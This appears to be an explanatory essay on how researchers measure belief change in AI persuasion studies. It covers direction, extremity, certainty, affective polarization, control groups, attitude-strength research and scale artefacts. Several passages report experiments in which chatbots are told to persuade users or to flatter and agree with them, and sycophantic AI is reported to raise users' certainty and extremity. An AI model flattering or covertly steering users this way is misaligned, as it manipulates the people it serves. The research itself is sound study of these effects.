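# Measuring Belief Change in AI Persuasion Studies: Direction, Extremity, Certainty and Feelings Towards Opponents

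## What belief-change experiments measure

Experiments on AI persuasion test whether talking to a chatbot changes what people think. In most of them, people give an opinion on a numbered scale, talk to the chatbot, and answer the same question again. For example, a participant might rate her support for a carbon tax at 80, where 0 means complete opposition, 50 is neutral and 100 means complete support. After talking for ten minutes to a chatbot that argues against the tax, she might answer 60.

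Her answer has moved 20 points towards the chatbot's position, from 80 to 60. It is now 10 points from neutral instead of 30, so her view is less extreme, but she still supports the tax. Nobody asked how sure she is of her view, so her certainty may have risen or fallen. She may well be surer, perhaps because she heard the objections, conceded some of them, and arrived at a milder position that she feels able to defend. Her answer also doesn't show how she now feels about people who oppose the tax.

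### The quantities and the questions behind them

An attitude is an overall evaluation of something, which participants rate from unfavourable to favourable. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses a typical question, "How strongly would you oppose or support the following statements?", followed by a policy proposal that people rate from 0 to 10. A belief is a judgement that a claim is true or false. Researchers can check a belief against the facts, but they often cannot do that with an attitude. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) used the same slider for both, labelled from "certainly false" to "certainly true" for factual claims and from "completely disagree" to "completely agree" for opinions.

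Wu and colleagues split such ratings into direction and extremity. They first subtract 50 from the rating, so that neutral becomes zero. If the result is x, the sign of x is the attitude's direction, meaning the side of neutral on which it lies, and the absolute value |x| is its extremity, meaning its distance from neutral. The participant above has x₁ = 30 before the conversation and x₂ = 10 after it. Both are positive, so her direction is the same, and her extremity has fallen by 20.

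Directional shift is signed movement towards or away from the position that the AI argues for. Let a be +1 if the AI argues for the policy and −1 if it argues against. Then:

directional shift = a × (x₂ − x₁)

In the example this gives −1 × (10 − 30) = 20. If the chatbot had argued *for* the tax, the same answers would give −20, meaning the person moved away from its position. A person has changed sides if x₁ × x₂ is negative. Here the product is 300, so the person stayed on the same side. Wu and colleagues designed their slider so that participants couldn't leave it at exactly 50, which put everyone on one side or the other. Many scales do allow 50, so researchers using them have to decide whether a move from 50 to 55 counts as changing sides.

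Certainty is how sure a person is of an attitude or belief. Measuring it usually takes a separate question, such as "How certain are you of your opinion on this issue?", with answers from "not at all" to "completely" that can be used without a formula. For a factual claim, one slider can measure both belief and certainty, because rating the claim 95% likely to be true also shows how sure the person is. Attitudes need separate questions because a person can be completely certain of a moderate position. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a paper on chatbots that flatter and agree with their users, therefore reports extremity and certainty as two outcomes. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, object that most studies treat persuasion as a single outcome, although one component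 can change without the others.

Two further quantities describe divisions between groups. Issue polarization is the gap between groups in their positions on an issue. Researchers ask the ordinary attitude question, ask which party people identify with, and calculate:

issue polarization = |average rating among Democrats − average rating among Republicans|

If Democrats average 7 out of 10 and Republicans 4, the partisan gap is 3. Hewitt and colleagues calculate this gap and the standard deviation of all the answers, which measures how widely opinions spread regardless of party. The standard deviation can rise while the gap stays the same, for instance if Democrats' answers spread out but both party averages don't change. Some authors also use "polarization" to mean the extremity of one person's attitude, which is different from both measures.

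Affective polarization is how much more warmly a person feels towards their own party than towards the opposing party. Researchers usually measure it with the "feeling thermometer" from the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. Respondents rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees, where 50 means no particular feeling, higher ratings are warm and lower ratings are unfavourable. Someone who rates their own party 70 and the other party 26 has an affective polarization of 44.

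The opposing party's average rating was 26 in the study's 2024 face-to-face interviews, down from 48 in 1978, according to Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). People who fill in the survey by themselves give ratings some 6 to 8 points lower, presumably because they feel no need to be polite to an interviewer. AI experiments mostly run online, so their raw thermometer scores are not directly comparable with the interview figures. Good Authority also warns against interpreting a low rating as hatred, because the question asks about favourability and warmth, and "the Democratic Party" may make people think of party leaders more than ordinary Democrats.

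### From two ratings to an effect

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran the standard experiment on 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their attitude to it on a three-item scale from 0 to 100, and explained the rating in their own words. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to a persuasive conversation or to a control group without one. They instructed the AI to persuade the participant to adopt a stance chosen in advance. The conversation could last from two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated their attitude again on the same scale.

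Because the AI's stance was fixed, it sometimes argued with opponents and sometimes with people who already agreed. Success with people who already agreed meant pushing them further from neutral. Hackenburg and colleagues also collected participants' confidence in their attitudes, but they gave this information to some of the models to tailor their arguments, and measured persuasion as a difference in average agreement.

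Researchers need a control group even when they have two ratings from the same person, because people's answers can change without any persuasion. The participant who went from 80 to 60 might have gone to 70 without the chatbot, after a few minutes' thought or a careless move of the slider. Nobody can observe her both with and without the conversation, but researchers can compare groups randomly assigned to have it or not. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from EGAP, a network of governance researchers, explains that random assignment allows researchers to read differences between the groups' answers as effects of the treatment. Chance alone decides who talks to the AI, so the two groups should be alike on average in everything else.

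The result is an average treatment effect:

average treatment effect = average second rating after the conversation − average second rating in the control group

If both groups start at 50, and the conversation group finishes at 56 and the control group at 52, the effect is 4 points, because the other 2 points of movement would have happened anyway. People's ratings vary a great deal beforehand, which makes the effect harder to estimate precisely, so researchers usually adjust for the first rating in a regression. This leaves the expected estimate much the same but narrows the margin of error. Researchers also need the first rating to see who changed sides, which they can't tell from final averages.

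The standard unit is the percentage point. On a 0–100 scale, an effect of four percentage points means that the average answer moved four points along the scale, not that four in every hundred people changed their minds. The two are easy to confuse because researchers also use percentage points for shares of people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) uses the unit for movement on an agreement scale, for the proportion of opponents who changed their minds, and for charitable donations, where one point is one penny out of a £1 bonus.

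Relative figures need similar care. In the 2025 experiments, telling the AI to rely on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive, a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

Some averages ignore the direction of change. Hewitt and colleagues report that individual answers on US political issues changed by an average of 0.94 on their 0–10 scale, equivalent to 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. This average counts moves up and down alike as positive numbers, and it includes ordinary variation in people's answers. It should be reported separately from an average treatment effect of 9.4 points, where opposite movements cancel.

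To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. They divide each effect by the standard deviation of the answers, which is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average. As a result, the same movement looks larger when people's answers were more alike to begin with. A 4-point effect is 0.16 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.4 if it is 10 points.

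### What the control group did instead

A four-point effect is a difference from the control group, so its meaning depends on what that group did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a video unrelated to politics or, in one of the two issue groups, sometimes looked at a blank page. A comparison with people who had no chat measures the effect of the whole chat, which includes not only the AI's arguments but also the novelty of the chat, the effort of putting one's view into words, and any guess about what the researchers hope to find. In *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, Porter and Velez (2021) discuss such "nonspecific effects", which come from incidental features of an experiment. They found that survey researchers are inconsistent in their use of placebos, which are control activities meant to account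 for these effects.

A control chat on an unrelated topic removes more of these incidental influences, so the comparison measures what discussing the particular issue adds to talking to an AI at all. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat about travel because half of their topics concerned AI chatbots, and merely using one might have changed people's answers. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conspiracy beliefs, the control conversations covered the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Varying the topic is sensible because any single placebo may have an effect of its own. Porter and Velez recommend averaging over many placebos, and they used the language model GPT-2 to produce 5,000.

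Other designs give the control group AI content but remove one element of the treatment. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) had control participants read an AI-written response in the same interface without being able to reply, which isolates the effect of the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2025 and found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message by the same model.

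A researcher can also compare a specially instructed chatbot with an ordinary one that has no instructions to persuade or flatter. This measures the effect of the instructions alone, which can be much smaller than the effect relative to no chat. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports both comparisons from one experiment. On subjective tasks, a chatbot with a more sycophantic prompt raised people's certainty by 0.196 standard deviations relative to no chat, while the ordinary chatbot raised it by 0.127. A report could therefore accurately give the sycophantic chatbot's effect as about 0.2 standard deviations relative to no chat or about 0.07 relative to the ordinary chatbot.

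The second comparison also uses a baseline that influences people. *Deflecting the Value Compass* notes that even a model told to stay neutral can shift preferences after a short exchange. An ordinary chatbot is a good control for measuring the effect of a change of prompt but a poor one for measuring how much influence chatbots have, because the comparison subtracts the influence that every user already receives.

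### Three ways to move four points

Suppose, then, that a well-designed experiment finds that "AI moved opinion by four points" towards a policy. Each of these three people moved by exactly that much:

| | First rating | Second rating | Extremity | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 20 | 24 | 30 → 26 | Opposed throughout |
| Conversion | 48 | 52 | 2 → 2 | Opposed, then in favour |
| Entrenchment | 76 | 80 | 26 → 30 | In favour throughout |

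A campaign manager wants conversions, because a vote goes to one side or the other. Someone worried about a divided public would welcome the result in the first row and fear the one in the third. Neither can get what they need from an average of four, which may also hide people who moved away from the AI's position.

Wu and colleagues sorted responses along these lines as weakening (9.0%), flips (21.0%) and reinforcement (28.7%). In the rest, people did not change their view or moved against the AI. The most common single result was reinforcement, in which people became more extreme in a view they already held. Much of this comes from the design, since reinforcement is only possible when the AI agrees with the person, which happened in about half of the opinion trials and 63% of the factual ones. A chatbot that argued only with people who disagreed with it would produce a different mixture,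 quite possibly with the same average belief change.

Some persuasion studies now report conversion, the share of opponents who become supporters, alongside the average change in agreement. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI moved agreement by 13.9 points relative to an unrelated chat, and 48% of the people who began opposed to a stance ended up supporting it. The 48% is a raw share with no control group's rate subtracted, so it includes the few people near the midpoint who would cross it just from being asked twice. The fairer comparison is with opponents who talked to human persuaders, 24% to 34% of whom ended up in support.

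## Why direction, extremity and certainty can come apart

The woman who moved from 80 to 60 on the carbon tax never said how sure she was, and researchers can't safely infer it from her ratings. People with extreme views are usually confident of them, so her move towards neutral may suggest that she lost some confidence. If that inference were safe, a single slider could measure both extremity and certainty. Psychologists who study attitude strength have argued about this since the 1980s.

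A strong attitude lasts, resists persuasion and affects what a person thinks and does. Extremity and certainty both predict strength, as do importance (how much the person cares about the issue), knowledge, and accessibility (how quickly the attitude comes to mind). Tormala and Rucker (2025), in the handbook chapter *Attitudes*, distinguish these predictors from strength itself, because someone can score high on one of them and still hold a view that is easy to change. In one of their examples, from the 1960s, people fully agreed that it is good to brush one's teeth every day but were very easy to argue out of it, because they had no practice in defending the idea.

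### One construct or several

Krosnick and colleagues (1993), in *Attitude Strength*, ran three studies of about ten such attributes, including extremity, certainty, importance, knowledge, interest and direct experience with the topic. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance a model of what produces people's answers, for example that two attributes both reflect a single hidden quantity, and then check how closely the model reproduces the correlations in the data. They also measured the attributes in more than one way, because two questions with the same format will correlate a little for that reason alone. A few attributes were strongly related, but most were not, and only a model with several factors seemed able to account for the pattern. They concluded that treating all the attributes as distinct makes the most sense.

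Other psychologists think that these distinctions add concepts for little gain. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, describe a long dispute between "lumpers" and "splitters". Lumpers point out that certainty, importance, knowledge and other features of strong attitudes are all associated with resistance to change, persistence and influence on behaviour, and that they form similar clusters across studies. Lumpers therefore think researchers may as well average these features into one or two indices.

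In a 1998 analysis of attitudes to capital punishment and abortion, Visser found that certainty and extremity clustered together, which complicates reporting them as separate outcomes. The analysis used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for clusters without a model fixed beforehand. Certainty and extremity had loadings (roughly, correlations with the hidden factor) of .75 and .83 for capital punishment and .79 and .75 for abortion. Importance, knowledge and careful thought formed a second cluster.

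Visser then ran confirmatory tests on the same correlations and reached a very different conclusion. A model that combined importance and knowledge into one factor fitted badly, with an error index of 0.37 for one issue and 0.39 for the other (0.06 or lower is acceptable). A model with a separate factor for each had index values of 0.03 and 0.06. The same data can therefore support either view, depending on the method. These tests covered importance and knowledge, so they don't show whether certainty and extremity are as distinct.

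Eaton and colleagues doubt that more factor analysis will settle the dispute. They suggest asking whether two attributes have the same causes and the same effects. If so, there is little point in separating them, even if they correlate imperfectly; otherwise, researchers need to keep them separate, even if they correlate strongly. Certainty and importance differ in their effects. People who were certain of a policy attitude were less likely to find candidates other than their own acceptable, while the importance of the attitude made no difference. Both predicted that people would say they intended to vote, but only importance predicted that they would actually vote.

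Extremity and certainty share some causes, which is probably why they often occur together. People become more extreme when they discuss an issue with others who agree with them, as Tormala and Rucker report, and they become surer when they learn that most people share their view. Talking with like-minded friends can therefore increase both. But views can become more extreme without gaining the durability that usually comes with certainty. After a difficult choice between two options, people tend to rate the one they picked more extremely, yet a small amount of negative feedback can then change their minds.

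The more direct evidence comes from experiments that change certainty without changing the attitude.

### A judgement about one's own attitude

A person's attitude to the carbon tax is a judgement about the tax, and their certainty is a judgement about that attitude. Rucker, Tormala and colleagues (2014), in *Consumer Conviction and Commitment*, call certainty "metacognitive", meaning a thought about one's own thought, and point out that it has no objective measure. Researchers can test people's knowledge with a quiz, but they can only measure certainty by asking people how sure they are.

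Rucker and colleagues give the example of two customers who turn down the same salesperson. One could hardly think of an objection and nearly gave in, while the other quickly found good objections. They now dislike the product equally, so they would score the same on an attitude scale, but the first has begun to doubt his view and the second is surer than before. Their certainty differs because they appraise the encounter differently. According to Rucker and colleagues, people consider whether the evidence behind their attitude is accurate, complete, relevant, legitimate and important, and also how it feels to think about the attitude or use it. For instance, one-sided information tends to leave people surer than mixed information does.

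These appraisals can be wrong. In one experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, people listed their thoughts about an issue and were then told that they had listed more, or fewer, than most others. Those who were told "more" believed they had thought harder about the issue, and they were surer of their attitudes.

DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020) found in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, a study of 106,050 people, that certainty is partly a stable disposition. People who are sure of their opinion on one topic tend to be sure of their opinions on unrelated topics. A high certainty score after a conversation with a chatbot may therefore reflect the person more than the conversation, especially in studies without random assignment, which compare people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't.

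People can also be unsure in two ways. Someone may not know what she thinks about the carbon tax, or she may know what she thinks but doubt that she is right. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker (2007), in *Unpacking attitude certainty*, call certainty about what one's attitude is "clarity" and certainty that the attitude is right "correctness". Researchers measure clarity by asking how certain people are that they know their true attitude, and correctness by asking how certain they are that it is the correct attitude to have.

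Petrocelli and colleagues ran four experiments. The first used factor analysis and found that questions about clarity and questions about correctness load on separate factors. That result alone would be open to the same doubts as the earlier factor analyses. The next two experiments looked for separate causes. Clarity rose when people expressed the same attitude repeatedly. Correctness rose when undergraduates who had given their opinion of a new university policy learned that most other students agreed with them. In the fourth experiment, clarity and correctness each made people more resistant to a message against their view.

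*Values and attitude certainty* (Blankenship, Kane and Machacek, 2022) showed that people who see an attitude as rooted in important values become surer of what their attitude is (clarity), but not surer that it is right (correctness). *Attitude Certainty and Conflict Style* found that correctness, but not clarity, predicted whether people would send competitive messages in a disagreement.

A question such as "How certain are you of your opinion on this issue?" mixes the two kinds of certainty. This is a particular problem for AI experiments because participants often rate their view, explain it in writing and then discuss it for ten minutes. This repetition should raise clarity even if the chatbot contributes nothing of value, whereas a chatbot that agrees with its user is closer to the feedback about other students. A rise in overall certainty could come from either repetition or agreement.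 Researchers could remove much of the effect of repetition by having the control group state its view just as often.

### Becoming surer without moving

In experiments published in 2002, Tormala and Petty told undergraduates that their university might introduce comprehensive exams in the final year. Students who failed would have to retake the exams and pass before they could graduate. Participants then read a message in favour of the policy, which argued that grades would improve, graduates would earn higher starting salaries, the university would be joining a national trend, and students could compare their scores with those at other universities. The researchers asked participants to list counterarguments, then measured their attitudes and how certain they were of them.

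Both message groups read the same text. One had been told that it contained the strongest arguments the university could find, and the other that the arguments were weak and that the researchers wanted reactions to all kinds of points. A control group learned of the possible policy, read an unrelated article and listed no counterarguments.

| | Control | Message labelled weak | Message labelled strong |
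|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: attitude | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| First experiment: certainty | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Second experiment: attitude | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Second experiment: certainty | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |
| Second experiment: correlation of attitude with voting intention | .68 | .72 | .89 |

Average attitudes did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. Students who thought they had resisted a strong message were more certain of their attitudes than the control group, but those who thought the message was weak were not. A study that recorded only attitudes would have reported that the message failed. In the second experiment, the more certain students' attitudes also corresponded more closely to how they said they would vote on the policy.

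Tormala and Petty explain the result as an inference. When people notice that they have resisted a strong attack on their attitude, they conclude that the attitude must be sound. Resisting a weak attack gives them little reason to conclude this, because they would have resisted it even if the attitude were mistaken.

Several findings support this account. The two groups' counterarguments did not differ in number, quality or focus, but the students who became surer believed that they had defended their views more successfully. In another experiment, certainty rose only among participants whom the researchers had led to believe that they had resisted. In yet another, participants spent about 15 minutes on an unrelated task and then read a second message with new arguments for the exams. Those who had earlier resisted the "strong" message showed no significant change, while those who had resisted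 the "weak" one changed as much as the control group.

In the first two experiments, "resisted" means that a group's average attitude did not differ significantly from that of people who never saw the message. This is a weakness because individuals may have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out. Tormala and Petty's next study, from 2003, is better because participants rated their attitude and their certainty both before and after the message. A computer then appeared to compare their counterarguments with those of other students, and told them at random that theirs were strong or weak. Average attitudes did not change. Certainty fell among participants who were told that their counterarguments were weak, and held steady among the others.

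The 2003 study also shows that a message can weaken an attitude in ways that an attitude scale doesn't detect. Participants said how many phone calls they would be willing to make to tell other students about the benefits of the exams. Their attitudes correlated with this number at .42 when they thought they had argued well, but at only .16 (not statistically significant) when they thought they had argued badly. A chatbot may similarly leave people less willing to act on their views without changing any of their ratings.

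In later experiments, participants who argued against a message became more certain only when it came from a source with high expertise. This happened even when nobody had told them to look for counterarguments. The effect also occurred largely among people who were thinking carefully, either because of the situation or because they generally enjoy thinking. Both limits fit the inference account, since rebutting a novice proves little and people who are barely paying attention are unlikely to reflect on how well they argued. The exam proposal probably made the effect more likely, because it threatened the participants' own graduation.

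*Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023) used the same labelling trick with 241 students who favoured drug testing for welfare recipients. The students were told that they would read either the strongest or the weakest arguments available against testing. They all read three arguments and wrote down their thoughts, which a computer gave a made-up score of 9 out of 10. It told half of the students that their thoughts had refuted the message very well. Their certainty averaged 7.0 on a 9-point scale when the message was labelled "strong" and 6.12 when it was labelled "weak", with no reliable difference in attitudes. It told the other half that their thoughts had given great support to their own opinion, and the label made no difference to their certainty (6.53 and 6.66). People seem to take the strength of an attack as a reason for certainty only when they believe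 they have refuted it.

Trying and failing to resist a message can make people more certain of their new attitude. In work by Rucker and Petty that Tormala and Petty summarise, some participants tried to find fault with a very compelling message, couldn't, and changed their minds. Participants who had considered the message more objectively ended up with attitudes of the same direction and extremity, but were less certain of them. Those who had looked for flaws and found none apparently reasoned that the message must be right.

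In experiments with AI persuaders, participants often argue back. Two people who both move from 30 to 55 have changed sides and shifted by the same amount. But if one of them argued back first, that person may be more certain of the new view and may be harder to move back.

### When more certainty makes an attitude weaker

Researchers long thought that certainty "crystallizes" an attitude, or fixes it in place, because attitudes that people hold with certainty resist attack and predict behaviour. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) proposed instead that certainty amplifies whatever effect the attitude already tends to have.

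The hypotheses that certainty crystallizes attitudes and that it amplifies them make the same prediction for one-sided attitudes. Their predictions differ for ambivalent attitudes, in which a person has both favourable and unfavourable reactions to the same thing. For example, someone may think that chocolate cake is good because it tastes wonderful and bad because of the calories, and be quite certain of both. Ambivalent attitudes tend to be easy to change through persuasion. Making ambivalent people more certain should help them resist persuasion if certainty crystallizes attitudes, but should make them even easier to persuade if it amplifies them.

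Clarkson and colleagues ran three experiments in which they raised or lowered people's certainty in their one-sided or ambivalent attitudes. Greater certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and ambivalent attitudes less resistant, as the amplification hypothesis predicts.

In AI studies, therefore, a rise in certainty doesn't always make people more entrenched. Suppose that a chatbot carefully explains the case for and against a policy to a user, and she ends up certain that it has serious advantages and serious drawbacks. She may score high on certainty and still be easily persuaded by the next good argument. To tell whether people have become harder to persuade, researchers would need to measure their ambivalence as well, or present them with another argument and check whether their attitudes change.

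### A Bayesian example

The exam experiments worked through deception, which led people to misread their own success. But people can become more certain without changing position even without such a mistake. A small model shows that a perfectly rational person would also change certainty and position separately.

Suppose a commuter judges a new bus line only by the share of its buses that arrive on time. She doesn't know this share, so she spreads her belief over the possible values from 0 to 1. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to describe this spread. Here a acts as a count of the punctual buses and b as a count of the late ones, including whatever she assumed at the start. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, each new punctual bus adds 1 to a and each late one adds 1 to b.

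Her best estimate is the mean of the distribution, and the standard deviation measures how unsure she is of it:

mean = a / (a + b)

standard deviation = √( ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)) )

The mean represents the commuter's attitude, with 0.5 as neutral. She starts at Beta(6, 4), then sees 60 punctual buses and 40 late ones over the next few months, which moves her to Beta(66, 44). A second commuter starts as an enthusiast, at Beta(9, 1), then sees ten late buses in a row, which moves him to Beta(9, 11).

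| | Mean | Standard deviation | Probability that most buses are punctual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First commuter before: Beta(6, 4) | 0.60 | 0.15 | 75% |
| First commuter after: Beta(66, 44) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 98% |
| Second commuter before: Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 99.8% |
| Second commuter after: Beta(9, 11) | 0.45 | 0.11 | 32% |

The first commuter's direction and extremity haven't changed, because the new evidence had the same proportions as the old, but her uncertainty has fallen by two thirds. Her estimate is also much harder to change. Before the extra hundred observations, ten late buses would have lowered it from 0.60 to 0.30 and turned her against the line. Now they would lower it only to 0.55.

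The second commuter has changed sides, and his extremity has fallen from 0.40 to 0.05. He has twice as much evidence as before, but his standard deviation has risen slightly, from 0.09 to 0.11, because the new evidence contradicts the old. The last column shows that he was almost sure that most buses were punctual and is now only 68% sure that most are not. He still knows the share of punctual buses nearly as precisely as before, but his estimate is now so close to the midpoint that he can't be confident which side of it the truth is on. People asked how certain they are of their opinion might have either kind of certainty in mind.

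The model only shows that the quantities can change separately in a rational mind. It doesn't describe how students reacted to the exam message, where two groups read identical arguments and differed only in what they had been told about them. A Bayesian might still partly defend the students, because failing to be persuaded by the best arguments a university can find is some evidence against the position. Their mistake was to believe that these arguments were the best.

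The example works only because the share of punctual buses can take any value between 0 and 1, so the best estimate and the spread around it are separate numbers. A single claim, such as "tomorrow's 8:15 bus will be on time", is either true or false. A person can give it only one probability, p, which also determines the standard deviation of the outcome, √(p(1 − p)). A probability near 0 or 1 is both extreme and certain, and one near 0.5 is neither, so one slider can measure both extremity and certainty when the claim is factual.

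Extremity and certainty can also differ when certainty means how hard a probability is to change. The first commuter gives tomorrow's bus a 60% chance of being on time at both Beta(6, 4) and Beta(66, 44), but ten late buses would cut this to 30% in the first case and 55% in the second. DeMarree and colleagues similarly distinguish a prediction, such as getting 90% of the answers right on a test, from a person's certainty about that prediction, which may be only moderate. A probability slider records only the prediction, so researchers have to ask a second question or show people evidence against it to find out how firmly they hold it.

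## What rating scales can and cannot separate

A 4-point shift can mean moderation, conversion or entrenchment, and a group's average also doesn't show how many people moved. Suppose that three groups of ten people talk to a chatbot that argues against the carbon tax, and that the average rating falls by 4 points in every group:

| Group | Before | After | Average extremity | People who change sides |
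|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softened supporters | All at 80 | All at 76 | 30 → 26 | 0 |
| One convert | All at 80 | Nine at 80, one at 40 | 30 → 28 | 1 |
| Hardened opponents | All at 45 | All at 41 | 5 → 9 | 0 |

In the group with one convert, nine people didn't react to the chatbot and the tenth moved 40 points. Anyone who saw only the average might think the arguments had a mild effect on everybody. The standard deviation would help, since it rises from 0 to 12 in that group and stays at 0 in the other two.

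Researchers have to calculate extremity for each person before averaging. If five people rate the tax at 20 and five at 80, the average is a neutral 50, although everyone is 30 points from neutral. If all ten then moved to 50, the average would stay the same while extremity fell from 30 to 0. Similarly, a fall in the affective polarization index doesn't show which party people now rate differently.

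Direction and extremity also overlap, even when a study reports them as separate results, because both are calculated from the same pair of ratings. As long as a person stays on her own side of the midpoint, her extremity changes by exactly as many points as her rating. If a chatbot argues against everyone's view and nobody crosses the midpoint, "the AI persuaded people" and "the AI made people less extreme" therefore describe the same result. The two measures can only differ if some people cross the midpoint, or if the AI agrees with some participants and disagrees with others.

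### Changes that come from the scale itself

A person who starts at 95 on a scale from 0 to 100 can move up by only 5 points but down by 95. Studies of chatbots that agree with their users will therefore tend to underestimate the effect on people who already hold extreme views. In the slider experiment by Wu and colleagues, ratings moved towards the AI's position by about 25 points less when people thought that the AI agreed with them. Part of that gap arises because people have less of the scale left to move along when the AI is on their side. Someone who starts 30 points from neutral can move at most 20 points towards an AI that agrees with her, and 80 points towards one that doesn't.

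Limited room also makes it hard to say which of two effects is larger. *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects* (Krosnick and Schuman, 1988) describes a survey that asked Americans whether their oil would run out in about 15 years or whether there would still be plenty in 25. Changing the order of the two options shifted the answers of "very certain" respondents by 8.9 percentage points and those of less certain respondents by 18.3. The very certain respondents therefore appear about half as susceptible. But few of them said the oil would run out under either order (7.8% and 16.7%), so their answers had less room to vary. Measured in odds, the effect was about the same in both groups. The change in order multiplied the odds of answering that the oil would run out by 2.4 among the very certain and by 2.2 among the rest.

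Regression to the mean causes trouble when researchers select people for their extreme ratings. Some of those people gave a more extreme answer than they usually would, and their next answer will tend to be closer to the average. If the first and second ratings have the same average and spread, and r is the correlation between them, then:

expected second rating = average + r × (first rating − average)

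If a group's average rating is 50 and its first and second ratings have a correlation of 0.8, people who first answer 90 will average 82 the second time, even if nobody talks to them in between. Researchers who recruited only such people and had no control group would mistake this 8-point drop for moderation caused by their chatbot. Ratings move towards the group's average, which may be far from neutral. If the average is 75, people who first answer 45 should average 51 the second time, so a chatbot that argued in favour would appear to have turned opponents into supporters. A control group selected in the same way solves the problem, because its ratings drift just as much.

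Random variation can also look like extremity. Imagine someone who is truly neutral but whose answers vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 10. She may answer 43 one day and 59 the next, and either answer counts as some distance from neutral. If her errors follow a normal distribution, her average extremity is:

10 × √(2/π) ≈ 8

If a confusing conversation raised the standard deviation to 15, her measured extremity would rise to 12 even though she still had no leaning. The same noise hardly affects the measured extremity of someone whose true position is 30 points from neutral, because errors in the two directions cancel. The artefact is therefore worst among people near the middle, who are also most likely to appear to change sides because of noise alone.

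### Unequal reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them, as opposed to noise. Noise in an outcome doesn't bias the average effect in points, because the errors cancel out across people. It does increase the standard deviation, and researchers divide by this when they put different outcomes on a common scale. The result is:

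observed standardised effect = true standardised effect × √reliability

Experiments often measure attitudes more reliably than certainty. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) combined three attitude questions into an index with a reliability of 0.90, at which a true effect of 0.30 standard deviations would appear as 0.28. Studies often measure certainty with a single question. If that question had a reliability of 0.5, the same true effect would appear as 0.21. A chatbot that changed attitudes and certainty equally would then seem to have changed attitudes more.

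Two outcomes from the same slider can differ in reliability. If attitudes follow a normal distribution centred on neutral, a slider with a reliability of 0.75 gives extremity scores with a reliability of only about 0.52. This is because extremity ignores which side of neutral a person is on, which discards much of the real difference between people but keeps most of the noise. Researchers can correct for this by dividing each effect by the square root of the outcome's reliability, but they first need to estimate that reliability by asking several questions or repeating the same one. Comparing raw points doesn't help, because certainty and attitude are measured in different units.

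### A slider without a midpoint

Wu and colleagues made an unusually detailed attempt to derive several kinds of change from one slider. They gave 304 US adults 24 statements each, half factual claims and half opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Participants rated a statement, read a short AI-written response and rated the statement again, with their first answer still marked on the slider. They didn't converse with the AI. Its responses to factual claims were always correct, though participants didn't know this.

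The researchers varied how detailed the responses were and how confident they sounded. A response with little detail had one citation and one fact, while a detailed one had at least two of each, plus statistics. Low-confidence responses included hedges such as "I'm not sure", high-confidence ones included words such as "undoubtedly", and medium-confidence ones had neither.

Wu and colleagues call a change of sides a "belief switch" and signed movement towards the AI's position a "belief shift". They sorted the responses into five categories, including flips, reinforcement and weakening. The table's last column uses the position participants thought the AI had taken, which participants got wrong in 9.8% of cases.

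| Category | What the person did | Share | Share by perceived AI position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | Disagreed with the AI, then crossed to its side | 21.0% | 23.6% |
| Reinforcement | Agreed with the AI and became more extreme | 28.7% | 32.6% |
| Weakening | Disagreed and moved closer to neutral without crossing | 9.0% | 9.6% |
| Unchanged | Gave the same rating | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Deviation | Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% | 12.2% |

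Much of the deviation came from participants misreading the AI's position rather than rebelling against it. Participants deviated in 75% of the cases where they had mistaken the AI's position and in 13% of the others. Hedged responses produced more deviation (22.7%) than medium- or high-confidence ones (about 17.5% each, calculated from the counts). The paper also gives a figure of 45.1% for high confidence, which must be an error. Nobody rated the statements twice without an AI response in between, so we cannot tell how much of each category is ordinary variation. Marking the first answer on the slider probably reduced that variation, though it may also have encouraged people to stay consistent.

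Because the scale has no midpoint, someone with no opinion has to answer 49 or 51. If she picks the other one later, that counts as a switch, just as a move from 10 to 90 would. Evidence from older surveys suggests that leaving out the midpoint mostly affects weakly held attitudes. In one of Krosnick and Schuman's experiments, on penalties for using marijuana, offering the middle option "about the same as they are now" raised the share of people choosing it by 9.5 percentage points among those with strong feelings and by 23.2 among the rest.

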